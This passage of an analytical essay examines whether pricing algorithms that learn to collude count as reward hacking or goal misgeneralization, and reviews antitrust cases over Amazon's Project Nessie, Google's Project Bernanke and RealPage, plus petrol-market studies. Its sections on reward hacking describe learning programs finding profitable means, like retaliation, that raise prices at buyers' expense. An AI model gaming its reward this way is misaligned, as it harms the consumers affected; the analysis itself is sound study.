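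Collusion did not last in Luo and colleagues' market when one firm's cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8. The firm with lower costs chose policies that had colluded little in training, because it could gain more by competing. Calvano and colleagues found a profit gain of 76 per cent when one firm's cost was twice the other's, but their firms could not choose different software. Equal costs didn't guarantee high prices in Luo and colleagues' market either. When both costs were 0.8, there was an equilibrium in which both firms chose policies that had colluded little.

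### Comparison with goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong outcome. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues moved the coin that an agent was meant to collect. The agent still got past obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the right-hand end of the level instead of collecting the coin. Shah and colleagues (2022) described an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and lost reward.

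Both agents still did something well after the change. A frozen pricing policy seems to lose competence when it is used against a rival it didn't train with, because it is hard to name an outcome that it still brings about reliably. It doesn't keep prices or profits high, and where it ends up often depends on the starting prices.

The programs that could see only their own prices come closer to goal misgeneralization, because they kept their prices high against rivals they had not trained with. If one of them kept charging the monopoly price in Calvano and colleagues' market while its rival charged the competitive price, it would earn 0.118 per period instead of the 0.223 it would earn by also charging the competitive price. It would be acting as if it had learned to pursue a high price instead of profit. But repeating a price takes very little competence, and habit would explain the behavior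 equally well.

### Does failed transfer count against a goal?

What the failure with new rivals shows depends on which system is supposed to have the goal. A frozen pricing table takes in past prices but not profits, so it cannot respond when profits fall. It would probably fail with a new rival whether or not the process that trained it was pursuing profit, so the failure is almost no evidence about that process (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). The failure is stronger evidence against the idea that each program learned a general strategy for colluding with any rival. If that were true, many more of the 2,000 new pairings should have kept their prices high.

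Lack of competence could explain away any failure that counts against a claim about a goal, so that explanation needs independent support. There is some here, since a program that trains with one partner gets little practice with the situations a different partner creates. The table format is not the obstacle, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's handwritten punishment rules fit in the same table. A fairer test would train programs with many partners before freezing them and introducing a new one. If those programs still failed, inexperience would be a much weaker explanation. However, Arslan and colleagues' results suggest that training with many partners may itself reduce high pricing, which would leave less to transfer.

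Re-learning is better evidence of goal-directedness, but in the learner rather than the frozen policy. After rematching, a program's profits fall, its prices change, and its profits recover, which a fixed habit would not produce. But because prices and profits rose together, the recovery does not show whether the learner was pursuing profit or was biased towards high prices. Researchers could test this by rematching programs with a rival that always charges the competitive price. A learner that pursues profit should then lower its price to about that level, while one with a persistent bias would stay above it.

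Neural-network programs might transfer better than table-based ones, because what they learn about one price also changes their estimates for similar prices. Frick suggests pairing an already trained network with a rival that learns from scratch, but leaves the experiment to future work.

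## Whether collusion is a proxy failure or success at the firm's goal

A pricing program that learns to keep prices high costs buyers money, but its owner may have no complaint. That makes learned collusion an awkward example of a machine pursuing a proxy. The objection has four steps:

1. The program's reward is profit.
2. The firm that runs the program wants profit.
3. Collusion raises profit.
4. So the program has done what its owner wanted and has gamed nothing.

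In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the algorithms are rewarded for profit, and collusion raises it. Whether collusion is a proxy failure therefore depends mainly on whether profit is all the firm wants, and on what counts as gaming.

### What counts as gaming a reward

Researchers use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" for cases where a system scores well on its reward but badly on what the reward stood for. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if they rank some two policies, π and π′, in opposite orders:

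J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected total rewards under the two reward functions. Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer the other two. If the robot earns equal reward for the attic and the bedroom, there is no such conflict, even though the reward leaves out the kitchen.

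Reward hacking requires a proxy that ranks some policies differently from the true goal. If the firm's goal is exactly the discounted profit that the program learns from, the two rank every policy alike, so collusion isn't reward hacking and the objection is right.

Once the target differs at all, though, the definition is very easy to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a program may use any policy, including randomized ones, two reward functions conflict unless they rank all policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same. Hackability therefore means that a conflict is possible, but it is little evidence of whether a program has exploited it. The definition is also symmetric, so it doesn't identify which function is the proxy.

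*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more demanding definition of reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and the system must do worse on the true reward than that policy does. The base policy might be typical human driving for a self-driving car, and ordinary competition is a natural choice for a pricing algorithm.

### The firm, its rivals and the public

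Whether collusion looks like gaming depends on whose target we use. Consumer surplus is the most that buyers would have paid minus what they did pay. In the simulated market, a standard formula puts it at μ × ln(e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + 1) per customer, which gives these results for a single period:

| Prices | Firm A's profit | Both firms' profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 0.223 | 0.446 | 0.715 |
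| Both charge the monopoly price | 0.338 | 0.675 | 0.327 |
| A undercuts, B charges the monopoly price | 0.412 | 0.612 | 0.457 |

For firm A, if its target is its own profit, the reward and the target are the same and there is no proxy gap.

For the two firms together, the target is joint profit, and each program's own profit is an imperfect proxy for it. Undercutting raises the undercutter's profit for that period but lowers the total. Competition is therefore the proxy failure, because programs that chase their own immediate profit reduce the joint total to 0.446. Learned retaliation closes the gap by making undercutting expensive.

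When the price moves from the competitive to the monopoly level, buyers lose 0.388 and the firms gain only 0.229, because some customers stop buying. But nobody gave the program its reward on the buyers' behalf, so it isn't obvious that profit was ever a proxy for their welfare. One could argue that societies let firms pursue profit because, under competition, firms usually earn more by offering buyers a better deal. Profit would then be the public's proxy for buyers' welfare, and collusion would make it a bad one, because colluding firms earn more by offering a worse deal.

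Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, whether collusion counts as reward hacking depends on the market. If prices in the simulated market vary at random, a firm tends to earn most when its rival's price is high, which is when buyers do badly. Profit and consumer surplus are then negatively correlated, so profit isn't a proxy for consumer surplus, and collusion is an ordinary conflict of interest. In a real market, where firms also earn more by cutting costs or improving products, the correlation under competition could well be positive, and the same collusion would then count as reward hacking.

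### Firms that want more than profit

Few firms would accept higher profit regardless of the consequences. Collusion adds 0.115 per period to each firm's profit, so a firm that expects fines, damages and lost goodwill to cost it more than that is better off at the competitive price. A program whose reward omits those costs still earns more reward at the monopoly price, so in that case its reward is a poor proxy for the firm's goal.

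Even when collusion carries no legal risk, the program's objective can differ from the firm's goal because the firm may value customer trust. If prices change hourly and the discount factor is 0.95 per pricing period, a euro lost a week from now counts for less than a fiftieth of a cent today. A program with those settings gives practically no weight to customers who leave over several months, although its owner might care about them a great deal.

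If a firm would forbid collusion once it knew about it, then its reward function, like that of the robot rewarded only for the attic, leaves out something important enough to reverse the ranking of outcomes. But any firm can claim after an investigation begins that it would have forbidden collusion. More convincing evidence would be an earlier instruction or price cap that cost the firm money, or a decision to switch the program off before anyone outside complained. A firm that learns why its prices are high and leaves the program running has shown that it tolerates the result.

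Honest firms may also have trouble finding out whether their algorithms collude. Hartline points out that someone reading the source code of programs like Calvano and colleagues' would find no intent to collude, because the retaliation is in the values the programs learn.

A firm might instead choose a program because it tends to collude, as firms did in one equilibrium of Luo and colleagues' simulation. The software still learns its responses, but the firm has selected the outcome, so the goal-directed system is the firm and its software together. In this case there is no gap between the proxy and the firm's goal, and the high price doesn't surprise the firm.

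### High prices from missed opportunities

Some programs, including most of the Q-learning programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso audited, charge high prices because they haven't found a better response. They earn less reward than they could, so this is neither faithful pursuit of profit nor gaming.

Prices alone may not show why a seller charges a high price. A shrewd seller might commit to one because it expects rivals to follow with fairly high prices of their own. Hartline notes that nobody could distinguish this seller from an "ignorant seller" that posts a high price without knowing whether it is a good one.

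More training might show whether high prices come from poor search or from learned retaliation. In the reward hacking that Skalse and colleagues illustrate, the true reward rises at first as a system gets better at raising its proxy, then collapses while the proxy keeps rising. If high prices come from poor search, better search should uncover profitable undercutting, and buyers should benefit. In work by Asker and colleagues, programs that estimated what every other price would have earned typically ended at the competitive price. But better search could also teach a program with memory to retaliate more effectively, so falling prices would be more informative than prices that stay high.

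### Agreement and parallel conduct

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price fixing, applies only to agreements. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, said that plaintiffs must show something like a "meeting of minds" between competitors, and that parallel prices aren't enough. Those relying on circumstantial evidence also need "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interest, or signs of a traditional conspiracy.

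In a market with few sellers, even a motive to collude and actions that appear to go against a seller's own interest may be weak evidence of an agreement. The Third Circuit explains that such sellers may hesitate to undercut because rivals can easily notice and cut their own prices. Calvano and colleagues think their programs learned something close to this. Hartline describes tacit collusion of this kind as legal under current doctrine, so two firms whose programs learned it independently would probably not have broken Section 1.

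If the firm's goal is lawful profit, the proxy diverges from the goal only when the program earns profit unlawfully. Independent learners that collude tacitly could therefore satisfy even a firm that carefully obeys American antitrust law.

European Union and British law also cover "concerted practices", a looser form of knowing coordination, but let firms adapt independently to rivals' prices. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm can't escape liability for illegal pricing by blaming an algorithm.

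Hartline favours a test that avoids the question of agreement. A seller has swap regret if it could have earned more by replacing every use of one price with another, with rivals' prices unchanged. In den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, two firms that always charge the high price earn 0.3375 each. Either could have earned 0.3679 by always charging the low price instead, so each has a regret of 0.0304 per period. Both would fail a strict enough test, whether they had learned to retaliate or had blundered.

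A regulator could estimate swap regret from market data without seeing any code, but halving the regret it tolerates would roughly quadruple the data it needs. The test can also miss high prices if the regulator doesn't know a seller's costs, because a collusive price may look like a competitive price for a seller with higher costs.

### Shared pricing software

Most of the recent American cases concern firms that used the same supplier's software, which again raises the possibility of an agreement. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Judge Bea (2025) wrote for the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, about hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed the same price-recommendation software. The plaintiffs did not allege that the software used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. The court held that the hotels did not break the law merely by licensing the software independently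 and then charging higher prices. An agreement among the hotels to follow the recommendations would have been illegal, but the plaintiffs had dropped that claim on appeal. On April 20, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026).

Three months later, the Third Circuit revived a case about the same supplier and Atlantic City casino-hotels. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) calls it the first federal appeals ruling to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss. The lower court had found no allegation of pooled data, but the Third Circuit read the complaint as alleging that the software processed each hotel's private data along with its competitors' (Holland & Knight, 2026).

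The complaint also alleged that the hotels followed 90 per cent of the software's recommendations, and that in 2022 they rented 5 per cent fewer rooms than in 2019 at prices 25 per cent higher. Casino-hotels have an extra reason to fill rooms because their guests gamble. The court had to take the complaint's allegations as true and made no finding about how the software works. It borrowed a test from a former head of the Federal Trade Commission: if "a guy named Bob" may not collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

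RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, faced similar accusations. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes models that predict whether people will apply for an apartment or renew a lease, trained partly on competing landlords' private data. It also describes "guardrails", rules that override the models in ways that tend to raise rents. People wrote those rules, so high rents under this system would be weak evidence that the software had learned a strategy by itself.

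A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing. With narrow exceptions, its software may no longer use competitors' private data to recommend rents, and any private data used to train its models must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases. Any limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases. Several states are still pursuing their own claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). A court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million that ended renters' separate class actions (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

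California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to all industries and bans the use of a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains that an algorithm is common only if it has two or more users and uses competitor data. The law also creates liability for coercing others to adopt recommended prices, according to Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026). It makes conspiracy claims easier to bring because, according to the California Legislature's analysis, a complaint no longer has to allege facts tending to rule out independent action. New York's A1417B is narrower and addresses algorithmic recommendations for residential rents, according to Adams James, Ohana and Smith in *AB 325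 and SB 763*.

The RealPage settlement and AB 325 don't rule out the kind of program that Calvano and colleagues studied. Each of their programs uses only its own results and its rival's posted prices, which the RealPage terms would allow. AB 325's rule on common algorithms wouldn't apply if each firm built its own program.

### A harmful means that nobody specified

Even if the objection succeeds and the firm has no complaint, the four steps leave out how the program raised its profit. Calvano and colleagues' programs were not coded to cut prices after a rival did, yet most learned to respond in ways that made a single price cut unprofitable. The reward did not count the effect on buyers, who paid the higher prices.

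Learned collusion is evidence that choosing a goal doesn't settle the means, and that a learner can find a harmful means without any error in its goal. It is much weaker evidence that machines pursue proxies at their owners' expense. A program that fully shared its owner's desire for profit would have the same reason to collude, so collusion is about as likely whether or not that claim is true.

Even the claim about means needs qualifying. The researchers did not write the retaliation rule, but they made it possible to learn by letting the programs see rivals' past prices and give weight to later profit. Economists already knew that such a rule could be profitable in this setting. The court cases are weaker evidence still, because liability tends to depend on what people did, such as sharing data or agreeing to follow recommendations, so a strategy that software found entirely by itself is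 the kind least likely to reach court.

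## Project Nessie and Project Bernanke

Two American lawsuits have brought to light internal documents about Project Nessie, a pricing tool at Amazon, and Project Bernanke, a Google program that adjusted bids for advertising space. What has become public suggests that people worked out the strategies and used software to decide where to apply them, although both projects can sound like software that taught itself to exploit a market.

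### Amazon's rule for copying prices

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), Nessie was an exception to a pricing policy conceived by Jeff Wilke, the former head of Amazon's consumer business. Under that policy, Amazon's software matches, to the penny, the lowest price among the stores it monitors, whether that price goes up or down, and never undercuts it. Wilke called this a "game theory approach" in which Amazon would "never move first" to lower a price, and predicted that "prices will go up".

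The reasoning is that a rival gains few customers from a price cut if Amazon matches it at once, so the rival stops cutting. The complaint says Amazon concluded that the policy helped discourage Walmart from expanding a 2017 program of discounts for picking up online orders in its stores. The effect resembles the retaliation in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, but here an executive proposed the rule and explained in advance why it should work.

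The law firm BCLP distinguishes three Amazon algorithms in the case: this copying rule, one that penalizes sellers who offer lower prices on other sites, and Nessie. The FTC alleges that Amazon uses the first two to maintain a monopoly, and it challenges Nessie separately as an unfair method of competition.

If every store copies the lowest price, the price stays low until one of them raises it alone. GeekWire relays an example from former employees who worked on Amazon's pricing. Amazon and other stores would match a sale at Target and stay at the low price after it ended, because they were still matching each other.

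### How Nessie raised prices

The FTC alleges that Amazon found a profitable way to go first:

1. In the early 2010s, Amazon tested whether other stores' pricing software followed its prices. It found that "in many cases competitors match us at the higher price".
2. It built Nessie to predict, for a given product, how likely the store or stores with the lowest price were to follow an increase.
3. Where they were most likely to follow, Amazon set aside its copying rule and raised its own price.
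4. It then waited. Rivals often took some time to follow, and until they did, shoppers could find a lower price elsewhere.
5. Once a rival had matched the increase, Amazon kept the higher price.

According to the complaint, Amazon decided that raising a price was worth the risk if other stores followed at least 20 per cent of the time. A success rate that low can be enough because a failed increase can be reversed quickly, so it does not last as long as a successful one may.

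In an invented example, an item costs Amazon $16 and sells for $20 both there and at a rival store. Amazon sells 100 a day and earns $400. If it raises its price to $22 and the rival stays at $20, Amazon sells only 50 a day and earns $300, so waiting a week for the rival to follow costs it $700. If the rival then follows, Amazon sells 90 a day and earns $540, which is $140 more than before. Over 25 days the extra comes to $3,500, five times the cost of waiting. If Amazon goes back to $20 after a week whenever the rival doesn't follow, it breaks even when one attempt in five succeeds. Shoppers lose more than Amazon gains, since those who still buy from Amazon pay an extra $180 a day in total.

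The complaint dates Nessie's start to 2014 in one paragraph and 2015 in another. In April 2018, the tool set the prices of more than 8 million items that customers bought for almost $194 million. Amazon estimated that Nessie added $334 million to its profit that year and more than $1 billion from 2016 to 2018. According to the complaint, Nessie also added $363 million to Amazon's profit in 2015 while lowering its sales revenue. These figures exclude what shoppers overpaid at other stores that followed Amazon's price increases.

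According to the FTC, people at Amazon also managed the tool closely. They limited and rotated the products it covered to reduce the risk of a backlash. They paused it for the holiday season and Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale, when the press and the public were paying more attention. In January 2017 they ran it on twice as many products as before the holidays to recover the profit they had missed. Later that year they widened its use to help close a projected $450 million shortfall in operating profit. Amazon switched Nessie on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019. The FTC attributes the last pause, in 2019, to scrutiny from regulators. It says that in January 2022 Doug Herrington, who ran Amazon's stores, asked about turning Nessie back on, "perhaps with some new targeting logic".

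### Amazon's explanation

Amazon says the FTC has misunderstood the tool. Its spokesperson told Courthouse News that Nessie was meant to stop price matching from driving prices "so low that they were unsustainable". The spokesperson said Amazon ran it for a few years on some products, found that it didn't work as intended and scrapped it. GeekWire reports that an Amazon blog post in 2018, before the lawsuit, called Nessie a system for monitoring "spikes or trends" on its site.

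The two accounts are more compatible than they look. To raise a price that is stuck too low, a store has to raise its own price and hope that others follow, which is what the FTC says Nessie did. Profit would rise under either account, so we can't tell from the $1 billion what the tool was for.

The accounts differ more over which prices Nessie raised, and how far. If Amazon only wanted to undo accidental price wars, we would expect it to have chosen products whose prices had fallen well below their usual level, and to have stopped once those prices recovered. The FTC says that Amazon used Nessie on products it was already selling at a profit. If the complaint describes Amazon's documents fairly, Amazon also widened Nessie's use to make up for a profit shortfall, which fits the FTC's account better. A list of the products with their prices before and after each increase could largely settle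 which account is right, but no such list is public.

### The case against Amazon

In September 2024 the court refused to dismiss the Nessie claim. Amazon had argued that the FTC's claim came too late and conflicted with precedent (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate*, 2024). As in the Atlantic City hotel case, the judge took the allegations as true, so the ruling doesn't confirm them. The judge also split the case, leaving remedies until after a decision on liability.

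ITIF (2024), a think tank critical of the case, interprets the Nessie claim as an allegation of tacit coordination with rivals. The FTC may have relied on the FTC Act's broader ban on unfair methods of competition because the Sherman Act requires an agreement.

The trial was originally due in October 2026, according to Fortune (2024). A judge in Seattle will now hear the case without a jury from March 29, 2027, according to Rhodes (2026) in *Price Fixing*. That date may still change. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether to postpone Amazon's 2027 trials after a California judge called a January start in a related case unrealistic. The Seattle court doesn't appear to have ruled in 2026 on what Nessie did or whether it was lawful.

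### Google's auctions and Project Bernanke

Google acts for both sellers and buyers in many advertising auctions. When someone opens a web page, Google's exchange, AdX, can auction the advertising space for the page's publisher. Google's buying tool, Google Ads, bids in the same auction for advertisers, against other companies' buying tools.

AdX long used second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. AdTech Explained's *Google's Project Bernanke Explained* gives an example in which Google Ads submits two bids, $20 and $16 per thousand showings. The $20 bid wins, and the price is $16.

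Texas and other states allege that under Bernanke, Google charged advertisers based on a higher bid and paid publishers based on a lower one, according to AdExchanger's summary of their complaint. They allege that Google then either kept the difference or used it to raise a bid in a later auction. Techdirt's *States' 3rd Amended Antitrust Complaint Against Google Looks A Lot More Damning* (2022) explains that the states accuse Google of misrepresenting what kind of auction it was running.

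Suppose Google Ads has the $20 and $16 bids, and the best bid from a rival tool is $10. Google Ads allegedly leaves its $16 bid out of the auction, so the price falls to $10. The publisher gets $10, but Google Ads still charges the winning advertiser $16 and has $6 left over.

In the next auction, the best Google Ads advertiser bids $9 and a rival tool bids $12. Google Ads raises its advertiser's bid to $13 and wins at a price of $12. It charges the advertiser $9 and covers the other $3 from the money left over. Ignoring Google's fees, the two auctions turn out as follows:

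| | Ordinary second-price auctions | With the alleged program |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of auction 1 | Google Ads | Google Ads |
| Advertiser pays | $16 | $16 |
| Publisher receives | $16 | $10 |
| Winner of auction 2 | Rival tool | Google Ads |
| Advertiser pays | $9 | $9 |
| Publisher receives | $9 | $12 |
| Left with Google | $0 | $3 |

Advertisers pay $25 in total either way, but publishers get $22 instead of $25. If Google spent the remaining $3 on winning another auction in the same way, publishers as a group would lose nothing, but the rival tool would lose another sale. Evidence of harm to publishers therefore isn't necessarily evidence of harm to rival tools, or vice versa.

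### What Google admits and what courts have found

Google confirmed in a court filing that Bernanke used data about past bids made through Google Ads, according to Fox Business' *Google’s secret ‘Project Bernanke’ revealed in Texas antitrust case*. TechYes adds that the program used this data to change clients' bids and improve their chances of winning. ITPro's *Google secretly gamed its own ad system, lawsuit claims* reports that Google also acknowledged that it didn't tell publishers how the program worked, but said its data was "comparable to data maintained by other buying tools".

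The states allege that Google had more privileged information. In ITPro's summary of their case, Google knew what other buyers were willing to pay and could bid just enough to beat them. The states also cite a forecast, in an internal presentation from 2013, that Bernanke would bring in $230 million that year. Google replied that the complaint misrepresents its advertising business, and pointed to a British regulator's analysis that found no apparent advantage for Google.

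A federal court in Virginia ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized two advertising-technology markets, but the ruling doesn't confirm the states' account of Bernanke. It came in a separate case, brought by the Justice Department and a group of states, and Bernanke is not among the four practices that, according to Search Engine Roundtable, the court held unlawful: First Look, Last Look, Dynamic Revenue Share and Unified Pricing Rules. Bernanke is easy to confuse with Dynamic Revenue Share, which also helped Google win auctions, but did so by varying the exchange's own fee.

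On September 2, 2026, the Virginia court ordered changes to Google's advertising business but did not break it up (ABC News, *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*, 2026). The Department of Justice (2026) says the order bans Google from favouring itself in bidding. Google also promised that its buying tool would not bid in discriminatory ways that hurt advertisers and publishers. These terms might well cover some of what the states allege about Bernanke, but they limit future bidding and are not a finding about the past program. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (Montoya, 2026) argues that the ruling changes very little for Google's monopolies.

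Google is appealing the Virginia decision. In New York, Judge Kevin Castel ruled that publishers may seek more than $3.2 billion in damages over Google's conduct on AdX, according to Claims Journal's *Google Faces $3.2 Billion Damage Claims on Ad-Tech Monopoly* (2026). Google has asked to pause a trial there during its appeal (Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*).

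The Bernanke allegations come mainly from the suit led by Texas. Robertson reports that in 2022 Castel let the suit's main monopoly claims go ahead and said that Google may have competed unfairly through programs like Bernanke. But Castel was judging only whether the claims were plausible, and no court appears to have decided whether the states' description of the program is accurate.

### What people designed and what software may have learned

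Taking the FTC's and the states' accounts at face value, the work divides roughly like this:

| | Project Nessie | Project Bernanke |
|---|---|---|
| What people chose | To raise prices, wait and hold; the 20 per cent threshold; when to pause | To separate the two payments and use the difference to win other auctions |
| What a model predicted | Whether the cheapest rivals would follow an increase | Probably how a changed bid would affect the chance of winning |
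| What the software may have learned by acting | Which rivals follow, if Amazon refitted the model to their responses | Which changes win auctions, if Google updated the program with the results |

Amazon learned from the consequences of its actions when it raised some prices, saw that competitors matched them and built Nessie around that discovery. But people ran those tests and drew the conclusion, so the system that learned was Amazon's staff together with their software. Nessie also appeared to show foresight because it gave up sales for a while in return for higher profit later, but Amazon had judged in advance that the trade was worthwhile.

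If Amazon refitted the prediction model to the results of Nessie's own increases, the software did learn online, but only within the plan Amazon had given it. It could have learned that one store follows an increase quickly and another never does. That is much less than discovering, from prices and profits alone, that it is profitable to raise a price, wait and then hold it.

The history of the code would help show whether people wrote Nessie's plan or the software discovered it. If the pattern of raising, waiting and holding had appeared without anyone programming it, that would be strong evidence of a learned strategy. Stopping rivals from following Nessie's price increases wouldn't settle the question, because in either case a refitted model would predict fewer matches and Nessie would raise fewer prices.

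Google's use of past bids suggests that it tuned the program offline, but doesn't rule out frequent updates from live auctions. The program also has a different purpose from the bidders that advertisers use to pursue credited sales. Winning more auctions may suit advertisers that use Google Ads, but the states say it came at the expense of publishers and rival tools. On that account, Google's target conflicted with the interests of others, but there is no sign that the software pursued something Google didn't want.

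The public record is incomplete and selective. The FTC blacked out parts of its complaint, and in June 2026 the judge was still deciding how to treat claims of attorney-client privilege over Amazon's documents (Law360's *FTC, Amazon Must Answer Attorney-Client Privilege Questions*). The two sides have also argued about employees' messages on the app Signal, which Amazon says it disclosed voluntarily. Lawyers trying to prove that a company acted unfairly have much more reason to quote its executives than to explain how it trained a model, so a complaint would tend to emphasize human planning even if the software had learned a good deal by itself.

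So the public record is only weak evidence that Nessie and Bernanke learned nothing from their own actions. It is better evidence that people devised the central plans, particularly for Nessie, because the complaint quotes Amazon's early findings and describes the threshold Amazon chose. Engineers' testimony at the 2027 trial could show whether Nessie's model learned from the price increases it recommended.

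## What data from markets with pricing software can show

The lawsuits over Nessie and Bernanke revealed internal documents, but few companies face lawsuits over their pricing software. Researchers who study such software in real markets mostly work from price records, which show what a shop or petrol station charged and when, and sometimes its wholesale costs. The records seldom show which program set the price, what reward it learned from, or what it would have charged if a rival had acted differently.

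*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) describes the difficulties of such studies. Firms rarely announce when they adopt pricing software, and those that adopt it may differ from other firms in ways that also affect their prices. Even if the software did raise prices, it may not have done so through collusion. And if the firms did collude, their programs may have been following a rule that people wrote.

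### Why margins might rise after firms adopt software

Suppose two neighbouring petrol stations install pricing software and their margins (retail price minus wholesale cost) rise. The programs may have learned to respond to price cuts with price cuts. They may also estimate demand better than the managers did, for instance by detecting that drivers care less about price on weekday mornings. If both stations use the same software supplier, the supplier may pass information between them.

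People's decisions can also affect prices. A chain may tell its managers to stop pursuing higher sales volume when it buys the software. Managers can ignore the software's recommendations or stop using it, as some participants did in the laboratory market of *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*.

Speed alone can also raise prices, as *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) explains. A slow firm has little reason to cut its price if a faster rival will respond at once. Take Wu and Zeevi's market, where each seller's sales equal 2.5, minus its own price, plus 0.4 times its rival's, and the competitive price is 1.56. One seller changes its price weekly, and the other responds within minutes with whatever price earns it the most that week. If the slow seller charges p, the fast one's best reply is 1.25 + 0.2p. The slow seller knows this, so it expects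 revenue of

p × (2.5 − p + 0.4 × (1.25 + 0.2p)) = p × (3 − 0.92p)

This is highest at a price of 1.63, and the fast seller replies with 1.58. Both prices are above the competitive price, and both sellers earn slightly more than they would at that price, although neither has learned anything or punished the other.

Brown and MacKay (2023) develop a general model of this kind in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*. They also find that online retailers with slower pricing technology charged about 30 per cent more than faster ones for the same products. The figure compares retailers with each other, so it doesn't measure how far speed raised prices overall. Slower retailers may also differ in other ways, such as delivery or reputation.

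### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a government unit, which passes the data to price-comparison apps. This gives researchers an unusually detailed record and gives pricing software access to rivals' prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition: Empirical Evidence from the German Retail Gasoline Market* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses these data.

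They didn't know which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from four kinds of behaviour: how many times a day a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how its prices responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each station, they found the week when each behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes came within four weeks of each other. About a fifth of stations qualified. Some would have qualified by chance, but chance wouldn't explain why most of the changes came in mid-2017. Suppliers' advertising suggests that AI pricing tools became widely available in Germany at that time.

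Stations that adopted the software may have had unusual margins for other reasons, such as a better manager. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters often helps pay for the software. This works only if a brand's decision affects a station's margin through the software alone. It would fail if headquarters changed its pricing policy at the same time.

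According to Clark and Ershov's summary, adopting pricing software raised stations' margins by about 15 per cent on average. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. In areas with two or three stations, they rose only if all of the stations adopted the software. The size of that increase is less certain than the pattern, because Clark and Ershov put it at almost 40 per cent, while Ershov gave 30 per cent in a 2024 talk.

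The comparison between one adopter and two is the most informative part of the study, because the possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Only station in the area | One of two adopts | Both adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better demand estimates | Probably up | Probably up | Probably up |
| One station reacts faster than the other | No change | Up | Little change |
| A shared supplier coordinates its clients | No change | No change | Up |
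| Written rules that match price cuts | No change | Perhaps up a little | Up |
| Learned retaliation | No change | Perhaps up a little | Up |
| What the study found | No increase | No increase | Up |

Better demand estimates and unequal speed explain the result poorly. So does a brand-wide push for higher margins, which should also have affected stations without competitors. The other three explanations fit the result about equally well, so it is good evidence that the software weakened competition but is little help in judging whether the software learned to do so.

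Where all stations had adopted pricing software, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price. This result comes partly from the method, which uses faster responses to competitors as one sign of adoption. But stations did not become more likely to follow price increases, and the method would not by itself produce that asymmetry. Learned retaliation could produce it, but so could a simple programmed rule to match cuts and ignore increases.

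Timing is better evidence of learning. In a 2021 draft of the study, margins in two-station areas began to rise only about a year after both stations adopted the software. A rule that matches competitors' prices would respond to price cuts from its first day, so if such rules were responsible, the delay probably came from people. Managers may have taken a year to notice that undercutting was no longer profitable. Frick compares the German delay to the time people took to learn to coordinate petrol prices in an earlier study.

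Simulated programs learn much more slowly. German stations changed prices about once an hour on average, and at that pace even Frick's relatively fast learners would have needed almost six years. Commercial software may have a head start, since Clark and Ershov report that suppliers train it on past data before it goes live. They also say suppliers advertise it as learning from the sales that follow each price. But the study didn't observe the software, and in Sweden, where Friberg could see which software each station used, most of it was rule-based.

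### Repricers on Amazon

Pricing software can also lower prices. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff found that Amazon sellers who started using repricing tools cut their prices by 17 per cent, and that market prices fell by about 10 per cent.

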